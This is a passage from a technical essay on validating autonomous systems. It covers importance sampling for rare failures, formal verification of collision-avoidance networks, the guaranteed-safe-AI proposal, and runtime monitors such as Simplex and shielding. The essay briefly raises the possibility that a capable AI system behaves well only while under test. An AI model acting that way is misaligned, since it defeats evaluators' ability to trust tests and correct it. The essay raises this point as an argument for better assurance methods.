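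The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from −0.4 to 6.4 in 10,000, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only three collisions. An exact calculation gives an interval from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000, so the true risk could be a fifth of the estimate or almost three times as high.

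Running more simulations reduces the relative error slowly because, as with road deaths, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of collisions. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 collisions, or 333,000 simulations. For a system that fails once in a billion runs, it takes 100 billion simulations.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. Let P be the true distribution of trajectories and P′ another distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are more frequent. Multiplying and dividing by P′ changes nothing:

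P(failure) = Σ 1{τ fails} × P(τ)

= Σ 1{τ fails} × [P(τ) / P′(τ)] × P′(τ)

The last line is an average over trajectories that come from P′. The engineers can therefore simulate n trajectories τ₁, …, τₙ from the proposal and compute

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ 1{τᵢ fails} × P(τᵢ) / P′(τᵢ).

Each failure has weight P(τ)/P′(τ). Suppose the proposal for the toy problem raises the probability of an upward push from ¼ to ½, leaves a downward push at ¼ and lowers the probability of no push from ½ to ¼. Ten upward pushes in a row are then 1,024 times as likely as in the original model, so a collision they cause counts as 1/1,024 of a collision.

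The ideal proposal contains only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities:

P*(τ) = 1{τ fails} × P(τ) / P(failure)

Every weight then equals P(failure), so a single simulation gives the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires knowing P(failure), the number the engineers are trying to find, so in practice they approximate the proposal.

The textbook applies this method to a harder version of the aircraft problem, which starts 20 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 40. It first calculates the collision probability for a grid of starting states, then starts more simulations from the dangerous ones. With the same number of simulations, importance sampling produces 939 collisions and direct sampling 246. Both methods reach the same estimate by 50,000 simulations, but importance sampling is close to it within 10,000. The proposal changes only the starting states.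 According to the textbook, changing the pushes as well would produce still more collisions.

The chapter's text puts the starting altitude within 10 metres of the intruder's and the vertical rate within 200 metres per second. These ranges are almost certainly swapped, because the chapter's plot of the proposal has altitudes up to 200 metres and vertical rates up to 10 metres per second. An aircraft climbing at 200 metres per second would also rise 8 kilometres in 40 seconds, but the plotted miss distances extend to only about 1 kilometre.

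A poor proposal can be worse than ordinary simulation. Suppose the system has a fault that causes a collision whenever ten seconds pass without a push. Under the original model, a ten-second stretch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing no pushes. Under the proposal with extra upward pushes, the chance is only about one in a million, and each such run has a weight of 1,024. A set of 10,000 simulations from the proposal would almost certainly miss the fault, and the estimate would look precise while leaving out a risk of 1 in 1,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. One remedy in the survey by Corso and colleagues is to combine importance sampling with ordinary simulation. In this example, 5,000 simulations from the original model would run into the fault about five times.

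### Faster tests for driving

Most of a simulated drive in road traffic is uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations more often. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, their method removes from the training data the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The team tested the method with a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, simulating the surrounding traffic. They reported that it sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the upper end, a billion miles of ordinary simulated driving would be reduced to 10,000.

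Most tests of methods for finding rare failures had used simple driving models, which crash often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of these methods to the planning software of a commercial driverless truck from Torc Robotics. Torc supported the work and employs three of the paper's authors. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of random simulations, while the commercial planner did not crash in 2,000 runs.

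After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a neural network to generate position errors that lead to collisions. It simulates a batch of error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on those, and repeats. It produced 9 collisions in 300 runs.

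The method that found fewer collisions may have been more informative. Its collisions required errors about as likely as those in ordinary simulations, whereas adaptive stress testing relied on far less likely errors and tended to find variations on one pattern. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. In the other five it could have braked in time, so the researchers attribute them to the planner. Each of the nine cost about 50 cents in computing to find.

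By the 3/p rule, the 2,000 random runs without a collision put an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability in this scenario, if the error model is right. The two search methods do not lower that bound, because Warner and colleagues did not convert the collisions these methods found into a probability. Such a conversion is possible in principle. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering a diffusion model towards failures can be a form of importance sampling, with weights that correct for the steering. But the correction works only if the diffusion model generates every important kind of failure.

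Two other experiments suggest that this is hard to achieve. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21% of the generated sensor errors led to a crash, and the network covered about 80% of the failures that random simulation had found. It missed a few very rare ones. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a larger gap. At a simulated crossroads, collisions with vehicles from the north were so much more frequent than others that they soon dominated the training data, and the network overlooked collisions with vehicles from the other directions. Training a separate network for each direction solved this, but was possible only because the researchers knew which directions to separate.

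### When the model is wrong

Every probability in this section depends on a disturbance model, and the choice of model can affect the result more than the choice of system. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA results for the probability of a near mid-air collision in three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | TCAS, per 10,000 | ACAS X, per 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
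| LLCEM, from US radar data | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X does better than TCAS in all three, but the size of the improvement depends on the choice of encounters, and the absolute risk varies by a factor of more than 100. These simulations can support the claim that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but a claim about its collision risk in service also needs evidence that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

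Engineers can change a model to test how much an error in it would matter. *Policy Validation* optimises a policy for an aircraft whose vertical rate can change by 1 metre per second each second, then runs the same policy on aircraft with other limits. The policy is slightly safer with a limit of 1.25 than with a limit of 1, but with a limit of 0.25 it performs poorly from some starting states. For example, an aircraft might be flying level at the intruder's altitude when it receives advice to climb, 20 seconds before they meet. With the assumed limit of 1, and without random pushes, it reaches its full climb rate after 5 seconds and passes 85 metres above the intruder. With a limit of 0.25, it needs all 20 seconds to reach that rate and ends up 47.5 metres above, which counts as a collision.

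Engineers can also account for such errors when computing the policy. In robust dynamic programming, they supply several models, and the algorithm chooses the action whose worst result across those models is best. This protects against the errors the engineers have thought of.

Warner and colleagues account for uncertainty about the truck's sensors by treating their error model as an upper limit. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification would have errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe in practice. This argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. Their scoring treats errors at successive steps as independent, so an error of more than one standard deviation in the same direction for 20 steps in a row has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. If a dirty lens or a bad calibration makes errors persist, the probability could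 be close to 16%, even though the errors at each step are no larger than the specification allows.

Some events cannot occur in a simulator, however long the search. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise and every pilot followed the advice perfectly after a delay of five seconds, or three for later advice. The search therefore could not have produced the events at Überlingen, where one crew followed the controller instead. Other simplifications made the simulator too pessimistic. It left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, and Lee and colleagues think some of the sudden manoeuvres it generated are even rarer in reality than in their model.

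A more detailed simulator reduces such gaps but takes longer to run. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) combines a crude simulator with a detailed one. The algorithm searches mostly in the crude simulator and discards any failure that cannot happen in the detailed one. This removes false alarms, but a failure that neither simulator can represent stays hidden. To find such failures, engineers have to compare the simulator with the real system, for example by replaying simulated failures on a test track. Warner and colleagues did not examine how well their simulated collisions would carry over to a real truck.

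### When the search finds nothing

A failure in a realistic simulation is strong evidence that something is wrong, but finding none is much harder to interpret. Adaptive stress testing found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one. In an overview of these methods, Stanford AI Lab says more work is needed on how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failures.

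The 3/p rule does not apply to the runs of a guided search, because it requires a fair sample from the disturbance model, such as random simulations provide. A guided search may have concentrated nearly all its runs in one small region, and Beard and Baheri warn that learning algorithms tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found. Their own algorithm lowers the reward along a path once it has learned that path well, which steers the search elsewhere.

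Corso and colleagues describe several measures of how much of the space a search has covered. One places a grid of n points with spacing δ over the possible disturbance sequences and finds the distance dⱼ from each grid point to the nearest sequence tested:

coverage = 1 − (1/n) × Σ min(dⱼ, δ) / δ

The result is 1 if the search has tested every grid point and 0 if it has come nowhere near any of them. A high value is reassuring only if the grid is fine enough that no failure fits between its points. Such a grid is impractical even for the toy problem, which has more than 10¹⁹ possible sequences of pushes.

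Covering the states the system can reach is often easier than covering the sequences, since many sequences lead to similar states. But nobody may know in advance which states are reachable, so 30% coverage could mean that the search has missed most of the reachable states or that the other 70% cannot be reached. Some testers therefore stop when further runs no longer increase coverage. This rule is practical, but coverage also stops growing when a search is stuck.

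The 80% coverage in the diffusion experiment was easier to interpret because random simulation had found failures to compare against. For the commercial truck, random simulation had found none, so the same comparison wasn't possible. The safer a system is, the harder it is to check whether a search would find its remaining faults. To rule out failures entirely, engineers need an analysis that covers every case the model allows.

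## What formal proof can show

A simulator computes one trajectory at a time. Formal methods use mathematics to analyze whole sets of trajectories, so they can sometimes prove that no trajectory in the model violates the safety property, even when there are too many to list.

### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis starts from the set R₀ of all states in which the system might begin. Software then computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy one step later, and repeats this for each further step:

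Rₜ₊₁ ⊇ {f(s, π(s), w) : s ∈ Rₜ, w ∈ W}

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s, W is the set of disturbances the engineers allow for, and f gives the next state. If none of the sets R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on contains an unsafe state, the system cannot fail within the steps analysed.

The symbol ⊇ means that the computed set may be larger than the true one. Exact sets are usually impossible to compute, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is safe for neural networks because the enclosing shape contains every output the network can produce, so a property that holds for the whole shape also holds for the network. If the shape overlaps the unsafe set, this may be a false alarm, because the system may be unable to reach the overlapping part.

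Suppose a drone starts within 10 metres of its assigned altitude, and each second its controller removes half of the remaining deviation. After one second the drone is within 5 metres. Software that keeps track only of ranges gets a different answer. It knows that the deviation lies between −10 and 10 and that the correction lies between −5 and 5, so it computes

[−10, 10] − [−5, 5] = [−15, 15].

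The 15 comes from adding an upward correction of 5 metres to the height of a drone that is already 10 metres too high. That combination never happens, and the error from including it then compounds.

| Seconds | True deviation, at most | Computed deviation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 | 5 m | 15 m |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 33.8 m |
| 4 | 0.6 m | 50.6 m |

If the safety property requires the drone to stay within 50 metres of its target altitude, the analysis raises a false alarm after four seconds, when the real drone is almost exactly where it should be.

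One remedy is to split the starting set. If the software analyses positive and negative starting deviations separately, the computed deviation after four seconds stays below 26 metres and the alarm disappears. But the number of pieces multiplies with every additional variable. Another remedy is to use a shape called a zonotope, which records where uncertainty comes from. The deviation becomes 10e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The correction is then 5e, and the difference is 5e, which is exact. In this example, the zonotope's range after one second also lies inside the starting range, so the same argument applies to every later second and the proof covers flights of any length.

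A proof of this kind must cover every allowed disturbance, however unlikely. In the toy collision problem, a push is twice as strong as the system's response, so some sequence of pushes can steer the aircraft into the intruder whatever the system advises. The claim that the policy never leads to a collision is therefore false, and the engineers must either restrict the pushes or make a claim about probability instead.

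### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking explores every state a finite model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that lead to it. It works well for a controller's mode-switching logic, which has a manageable number of states. Some model checkers, such as PRISM, also compute the probability of an event over all the trajectories in the model.

Theorem proving works with symbols instead of lists of states. In the toy problem without random pushes, an aircraft is flying level at the intruder's altitude when it receives advice to climb, t seconds before the two meet. If t is at least 5, the aircraft ends up 5t − 15 metres above the intruder, so the gap exceeds 50 metres whenever t is 14 or more. This algebra covers every such t, whereas a simulation covers one value at a time. People build longer proofs with a program such as Isabelle, which helps construct the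 argument and checks every step.

In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) combine both techniques. Their tools translate requirements in a restricted form of English into formal statements and check these against models of the robots' software. The examples include a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. When the software model changes but the requirements do not, the tools can repeat the checks automatically. This is an advantage over operating experience, where, strictly speaking, the count of miles restarts with each update.

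### Limits of principle

A collision avoider is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a change of advice. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach a given state. This is true even for systems of simple clocks if one of the clocks can be paused like a stopwatch. Engineers can still prove particular systems safe, but any general tool will sometimes run forever or give up.

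For neural networks the obstacle is time. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known class of logic puzzles into networks. Each condition in a puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, a single ReLU is enough to compute

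y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A puzzle with n conditions has a solution exactly when the sum of the n values of y can equal n. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The difficulty comes from the two states of each ReLU. Once the software fixes which units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is linear and standard methods analyse it quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the algorithm that gives the paper its title, delays these choices. It searches for an input that violates the property, lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one by one. It considers a unit's two states separately only after repairing that unit five times. The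 researchers often found that splitting about a tenth of the units in this way determined the states of all the others.

### How large a network can tools handle?

The verification program Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove one property of 41 neural networks with 300 units each, and it ran out of time on four more. By the 2026 edition of the annual competition for such programs, three entrants could solve all 186 problems based on those networks, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

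| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

Size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are up to 18 times as large as the largest classifier, but they have only five inputs, each confined to a small range, while the classifiers have one input for each colour value of each pixel. The classifiers' 80% was also achieved on hard cases, because that benchmark's organisers had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

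For large networks, tools usually produce what *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls sound but incomplete results. Any proof they report is correct, but they may find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The properties proved are often modest. In image classification, a typical one is that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture will not change its label. This does not guarantee that the label is correct, or that the network will recognise a pedestrian in the next picture.

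Language models add a further problem because their inputs are sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every sequence to prove a claim about all inputs. According to the paper, proof is more promising for restricted sets of inputs that a formal grammar or a logical rule can describe.

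### One piece of advice and a whole encounter

The collision-avoidance networks in the competition come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The prototype advised turns using a lookup table that needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics, so developers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

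Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties. One is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied.

This applies only to a narrow set of head-on encounters, in which the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. They are then less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet, while a near mid-air collision is any pass within 500 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the advice comes far too late to prevent one, so this does not guarantee that the drone will avoid a head-on collision.

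Other properties failed. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could receive the worst score even when the intruder was distant and much slower than the drone. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property had been too strict. Another counterexample showed a real disagreement between a network and the original table that had already appeared in simulations.

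Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the advice turns the aircraft and the new position leads to new advice. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

Their algorithm works backwards from a group of states in which the aircraft are already too close. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice, then runs the networks to check whether they would have given that advice there. It repeats the process from the states where they would have. If a chain of these steps reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the algorithm has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.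 If every chain ends before reaching such a state, no such path exists.

The algorithm rounds the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which keeps the number of network runs finite. This divides the unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups. The algorithm usually found the first paths to a near collision within a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

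In one case, the system advises a slow drone to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the intruder still reaches it. In a more worrying case, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause.

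The findings of the two studies are compatible because they concern different claims. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved statements about single outputs in small regions of the input space. They did not prove that the aircraft would stay apart, which depends on a long chain of outputs, most of them outside those regions, and on how fast the aircraft can turn. Even if the advice to turn is right at every step, it can start too late to keep the aircraft apart.

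Bak and Tran also proved, in 32 minutes, that the system with rounding is safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The guarantee is limited because even 1,000 feet per second is faster than an airliner cruises, and the proof does not cover the original networks. Developers could make the proof apply by building the rounding into the product. The method only has to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size as long as they have few inputs.

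Simulation would have found only some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million encounters. None of the near collisions in the same-altitude simulations involved a drone faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one with a drone flying at 882 feet per second.

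Theorem proving has produced similar discoveries in the ACAS X lookup table. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) derives formulas for the positions and speeds at which given advice keeps two aircraft apart. The researchers proved the formulas with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, then compared them with the advice of the version of ACAS X then under development. In some encounters the advice conflicted with the theorem. Such a conflict does not always lead to a collision, because later advice may still prevent one, and the researchers extended their analysis to include it. Unlike stress testing, the formulas can also establish which situations are free of collisions, as long as the aircraft behave as the proof assumes.

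### Where proved code meets the rest of the world

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined what happens when a proof's assumptions are wrong. They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the proofs.

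Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified software around it, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, which are notoriously hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The researchers also learned from these results where to test, and built a toolkit that concentrates on the boundary. It can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

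The tools that verify neural networks have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The overall winner gave one such answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. One newcomer gave 955, partly because a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. Rounding errors also cast doubt on results, because most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Reluplex limits these errors but does not guarantee that they are harmless. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

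For a machine that moves, the boundary also includes its hardware and surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, applied formal verification to the design, and ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The testbed runs showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the hardware's limits. A proof could have revealed this only if the model had already included those limits.

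### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers nevertheless want to make proof the basis of safety for advanced AI. The best-known statement of this position is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
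- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a claim that harm is impossible.

A formal proof covers even situations that nobody has tested, which matters especially if a capable system might behave well only while under test. A proof also reduces the need to trust whoever produced it, because checking a finished proof is mechanical even if finding it was very hard. An AI system that nobody trusts could therefore do most of the work of producing a proof, which a small, well-understood program can then check.

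An AI system could write an ordinary controller for one task, such as balancing a power grid, and prove that the controller is safe. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying a large network directly, but it suits a power grid better than an assistant that takes on whatever its users ask.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. He thinks the most serious threats from AI involve people, biology and societies, and that nobody can model these precisely enough or measure the starting conditions such a model would need. He argues that better AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles soon.

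A defender can reply that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as it errs on the side of caution, as in reachability analysis. But the drone example shows that if the model allows for too much, the analysis raises alarms about safe behaviour. A system that may act only with a proof could then do very little. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful. Such models exist for two aircraft on simple paths, but for a conversation with a stranger about chemistry, it is hard to say even what the variables would be.

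Since then, tools have progressed more than world models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines with Dalrymple as its director. The 2026 competition offers some evidence that AI can take over much of the labour. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (of Bak and Tran) entered Vibecheck, a verifier they had built in two months with an AI coding assistant. According to Ladner and colleagues, it came second overall, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and had no answers counted as incorrect. If proofs took less work, engineers could verify more systems and verify them again after each update. They would still have to find out whether the assumptions hold where the system operates, and they can check some of those assumptions only while it is running.

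## What monitoring during operation can show

A runtime monitor observes the system in operation and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Its task is easier than a simulator's or a verifier's because it follows only the trajectory that actually happens. Engineers use monitors to check a safety property as the system runs, to detect inputs unlike those the designers planned for, and to switch to a simpler controller when the main one is likely to lead to an unsafe state.

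### Checking a property as it unfolds

Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point and cannot be undone, so a program can watch for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. To check this rule, a monitor needs to store only the valve's position and the time since it last changed.

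*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a monitor of this kind that checks the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. Monitors on the debris-grasping robot arm caught faults that engineers had injected. Such tests show that a monitor works for the faults someone thought to inject.

A finite run is not enough to judge every property. A monitor can confirm a liveness property such as "the lift eventually reaches the ground floor", but it can never refute one. It can neither confirm nor refute "whenever someone calls the lift, it eventually comes", because the next call might go unanswered and a call that is still waiting might still be answered. Engineers can turn this into a safety property by adding a deadline of, say, two minutes. But a deadline doesn't help with a claim such as "this aircraft fails less than once in a billion hours",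 because the claim concerns all the trajectories that could happen and the monitor observes only one.

### Switching while there is still time

A monitor that detects a violation only once it has happened is of little use when the violation is a crash. In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to act earlier, called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify. A decision module chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

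*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the list, not to add, delete or change items, and then check that the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

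A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. But the decision module only needs to know whether the fallback could still rescue the vehicle afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. The controllers then work together as follows:

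1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state the system would be in at the next check.
3. If that state is recoverable, the system carries out the action.
4. If it is not, the fallback takes over.

The boundary for switching has to lie well before the point of danger. Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and the fallback brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes v²/2b, or 40 metres. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, so the car may go on for T = 0.6 seconds before it slows. In the worst case the complex controller is accelerating during that time, at a = 3 metres per second squared. The distance needed is then

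d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b,

which comes to about 60 metres. A monitor that switched at 40 metres would switch too late.

The 60-metre figure also depends on the braking model being accurate. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 108 metres. If it switches at 60 metres, it hits the lorry at about 15 metres per second, even though every component worked as designed.

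The decision module also has to return control to the complex controller at some point. If it did so immediately, the complex controller might drive the system straight back to the boundary, and the two controllers could alternate rapidly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore has the module wait until the fallback controller has stabilised the system.

Working out which states are recoverable is the hard part of the design. Engineers can compute a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, that contains only recoverable states. This is quick to check in operation, but it leaves out many recoverable states, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary. Engineers can instead compute reachable sets while the vehicle is moving and switch to the fallback if the vehicle's set meets an obstacle, but a small onboard computer may be too slow for this. According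 to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), some designs check possible commands during operation and use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation doesn't finish in time.

Sha's preference for a simple fallback over a second complex controller is based on a reliability model that Foo summarises in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A program of complexity C developed with effort E works with probability e^(−C/E). With C = 1 and E = 10, one program fails with probability 9.5%. If three teams split that effort and their programs vote, the vote gives the wrong result with probability 17%, even if the failures are independent. If half the effort goes into a backup one tenth as complex, the two programs fail together with probability 0.4%, assuming independent failures and a decision module that always switches correctly. The figures are only illustrative,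 but they show why redundancy helps more when one of the components is simple.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on control laws that the 747 had used for over 25 years. Sha requires the normal controller to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

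A large advantage of this approach is that, unlike a record of miles driven, a proof about the fallback and the decision module still holds after engineers replace the complex controller. The standards body ASTM (2021) expects its standard for such architectures to provide a way to accept complex aircraft functions that have been difficult to certify with traditional methods.

The proof requires that the complex controller cannot corrupt or delay the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one operating system and it crashes, the fallback fails too. Sha and his collaborators proposed putting the fallback on a separate programmable chip to avoid this.

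### Blocking single actions

A Simplex fallback takes control for a while, whereas the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues propose corrects single actions and otherwise leaves a learning system in charge. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

To build a shield, engineers write down the safety property and a rough model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm treats these as a game in which the environment moves and the system responds. It finds every state from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions certain to lead to another such state.

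Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter each second, and between 0 and 1 litre leaves. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it means at least three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but opening the valve at that level could make an overflow unavoidable.

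The researchers prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. They also prove that no violation happens unless the environment first departs from the model, after which the guarantee no longer holds. If the valve in the example actually let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow it to be opened at 93 litres, which could bring the total to 102.

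A learner can also come to depend on its shield. If the learner receives the reward for the safe action that replaced its unsafe choice, training does not discourage it from making unsafe choices. The shield then has to stay in place after training, and testing the learner without it would give a misleading picture of the whole system.

In the toy collision problem with random pushes, a shield this strict would help little, because some sequence of pushes can cause a collision whatever the shield advises. Researchers have since developed shields that use probabilities, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), and shields that learn their model of the environment, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

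### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Simplex and shielding both work only if the system's state is known. A vehicle that steers by camera has to infer its state from images, and a neural network may infer it badly when the images differ from those in its training data.

A basic detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. An image with a brightness of 140 is 4 standard deviations from the average, so a detector with a threshold of 3 raises an alarm. Practical detectors combine many features, often taken from inside the neural network. They may produce a graded measure of confidence instead of an alarm, as *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) does for an aviation platform with a neural network.

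Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters more for a system that acts repeatedly than for one that labels single images, because an alarm at the first unfamiliar state could trigger a fallback before errors compound.

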